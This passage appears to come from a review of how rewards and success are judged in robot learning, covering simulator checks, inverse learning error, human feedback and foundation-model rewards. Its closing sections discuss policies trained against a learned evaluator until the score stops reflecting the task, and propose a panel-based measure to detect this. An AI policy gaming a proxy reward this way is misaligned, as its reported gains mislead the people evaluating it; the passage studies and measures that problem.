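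A simulator helps most when the reward depends on facts that a camera can only estimate. SimpleVLA-RL, a system described by Wan and colleagues, trains a robot policy using only the simulator's report of success or failure, much like checking an answer to a math problem. Starting from one demonstration per task, the policy became nearly perfect. A real robot needs another way to judge success, because no program has the exact position of every object. Even with those positions, some goals are hard to express as a formula. *Physical AI* notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but needs other evidence to tell whether something is clean.

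### Which comparisons rest on experiments

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on the same videos. The other surveys mostly compare methods by argument or by citing results from separate papers, whose tasks and baselines differ.

Arora and Doshi call their comparisons qualitative and say that IRL lacked a standard set of test problems, but some of the comparisons rest on proofs. With k features, the number of rounds grows in proportion to log k for Syed and colleagues' game-based method and k log k for one of Abbeel and Ng's methods. With 64 features, the game-based method therefore takes 1/64 as many rounds, ignoring constant factors. Arora and Doshi also cite a helicopter flight experiment in which maximum entropy IRL handled imperfect demonstrations better than maximum margin planning.

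Their claim that existing methods do not scale beyond "a few dozens of states" is much weaker. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study, which the survey covers, had more than 300,000 road segments, and the later Google Maps system had 200 million states. The claim may describe the typical experiment of the time, but IRL in general was not limited to that scale.

Arora and Doshi do recommend a common measure, the inverse learning error:

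ILE = ‖ V^E − V^L ‖

V^E lists the expert's expected return from each state and V^L lists the learner's, both under the true reward. From the courier's starting square, a robot that takes the short route instead of the path has an error of −4 − (−7) = 3. A robot that has learned a bed penalty of 6 instead of 5 still takes the path, so its error is 0. If someone fences off the path, the same robot may choose the detour over the short route and have an error of 1. A low error in one environment therefore doesn't show that the learner has found the right reward. Calculating the error also requires knowing the true reward.

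*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that interactive feedback has advantages over demonstrations. It says that demonstrations cannot reliably identify a reward, require a capable demonstrator, make it hard to outperform that person, and may not show what the person wants from a machine. Theory supports the claim about identifying a reward, but comparisons do not fully determine one either. The need for a capable demonstrator is plainly a problem for tasks like the one-legged robot's backflip. The survey also says that interactive feedback is much easier to provide, which is plausible for a single answer but does not settle which method needs less work overall. It suggests combining the two, and the time that Ibarz and colleagues saved by adding demonstrations to comparisons supports this.

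Schoepp and colleagues report that rewards from foundation models often match or surpass those that people design. Their evidence comes from the individual papers they survey, and at least one of those comparisons was uneven, because Eureka could select among many rewards and the experts could not. The survey also lists weaknesses, including sensitivity to prompts and invented details, but doesn't test them. Experiments with reworded prompts for Motif support the claim about prompt sensitivity.

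Zhang and colleagues caution that a better policy does not prove that a reward measures progress accurately. In Müller and Kudenko's door task, for example, a potential built entirely from wrong answers still helped the agent. Conversely, an accurate progress score may be too slow or too noisy to control a robot.

Wan and colleagues make the boldest general claim, that judgments become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. They base this on their reading of the literature and did not measure resources and credibility on a common scale. A simulator's success check requires few resources and is reliable if its rule describes the task correctly, so the claim depends on how often such rules exist. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that an evaluator's accuracy depends on what it judges. In one study they cite, the same evaluator's accuracy differed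 by eight percentage points between real videos and model-generated videos of the same tasks.

Wan and colleagues also found that robotics had hardly studied how far a policy can be trained against a learned evaluator before the score stops reflecting the task. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments now provide some evidence, for Robometer and RoboReward. To measure the problem more generally, the survey proposes scoring the policy before and after training, both with the evaluator used in training and with a panel of evaluators that the policy never trained on:

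share of the gain confirmed = Δ_panel / Δ_proxy

Here Δ_proxy is the rise in the training evaluator's score and Δ_panel is the rise in the panel's. If the first rises by 0.30 and the second by 0.06, only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's score. This comparison works only if the panel makes different mistakes from the training evaluator. For example, Robometer and RoboReward might not have caught each other's mistakes in the drawer task.
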